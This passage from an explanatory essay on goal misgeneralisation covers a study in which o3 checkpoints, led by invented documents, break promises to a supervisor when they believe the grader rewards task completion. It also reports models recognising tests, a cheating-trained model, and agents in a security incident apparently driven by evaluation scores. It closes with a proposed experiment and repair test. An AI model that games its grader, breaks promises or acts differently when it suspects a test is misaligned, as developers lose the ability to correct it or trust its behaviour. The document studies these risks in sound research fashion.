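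There is no sign that the Sokoban network was planning for the wrong goal. The agent that ignored the coin pursued the wrong goal, but nobody has shown that it planned. A pseudo-aligned mesa-optimiser would have to plan and pursue the wrong goal, and none of these experiments has found one. So far, the evidence for mesa-optimisation is much weaker than the evidence for goal misgeneralisation.

### What the grader wants

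Language models can acquire a proxy goal that a maze-running mouse can't, because their training data describes how developers train AI. A model might learn to give whatever answers the *grader*, the automated process that scores them, will rate highly. As long as those are the answers the developers want, the model will behave exactly like one whose goal is to do what the developers intend.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell whether a model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implies that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership prefers honesty, and the other implies the reverse. Both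 copies are then given a coding task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy should break the promise more often than the second if the model follows the grader, and less often if it follows the leadership.

They applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that the company had saved during reinforcement learning. These versions had received no safety training. Each figure is the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

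| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version often explained its choice in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, where the documents described preferences such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's supposed preferences influenced the model more as training went on, though the increase varied between tasks. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's leaning changed much less.

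They also compared an open model with a version that others had trained to cheat. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

These results are hard to explain if late o3 had only habits. The two copies differed only in what their documents had implied, and the late version adjusted its behaviour accordingly. That is roughly what we mean when we say a person has a goal, so "goal" seems a much better description here than it was for the agent that ran past the coin. The results also support the claim that training underdetermines goals, since pleasing the grader and doing what developers intend can earn the same rewards.

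Højmark and colleagues' results count to some extent against Turner's prediction that standard reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser. But they use a broader definition than Turner's, calling a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, even if it wants approval only to avoid being retrained. Their experiments don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else.

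A model that follows the grader is also difficult to correct. Developers can add training cases where a proxy and the intended goal diverge, as with the moved coin, but a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments will do well in those too. Punishing it for a broken promise may only teach it that this particular grader penalises broken promises. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognise such tests. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

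Some evidence of similar behaviour comes from outside experiments designed to find it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents involved in a security incident that July seemed motivated mainly by how their evaluation was scored.

### A test before and after repair

The method of Højmark and colleagues could be the core of a test to distinguish the three positions. Suppose researchers train twenty copies of a model to write reports, changing only the random order of the training examples. During training, the automated grader always rewards what users want. The researchers then use invented documents to give each copy two sets of beliefs, as before. In one set, the grader gives short reports higher scores and users prefer long ones, and in the other the reverse is true. They do the same for tasks unlike any in training, such as planning a journey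 or deciding whether to admit a mistake. The tasks have to look like ordinary work so that the models don't treat them as tests.

If "goal" is a poor description of these models, their behaviour should hardly depend on the documents, or they should follow the grader in one kind of task and the users in another for no consistent reason. If the models do have goals and the rewards did not determine which ones, each copy should behave consistently across tasks, but some copies should follow the users and others the grader. A result in which all twenty copies follow the grader would support the stronger claim that training tends to produce the wrong goal by default, while one in which all twenty follow the users would count against it.

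The researchers would then give the copies to a separate team to find out whether developers can correct the fault. The team would have a month to try any repair, but wouldn't know which copies followed the grader or what the final test would involve. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with new preferences and new kinds of task. If the repaired copies followed the users in every task, developers would have shown that they can correct a wrong goal, which evolution couldn't do. If the copies followed the users only in tasks that resembled the repair, the team would have hidden the wrong goal without removing it.
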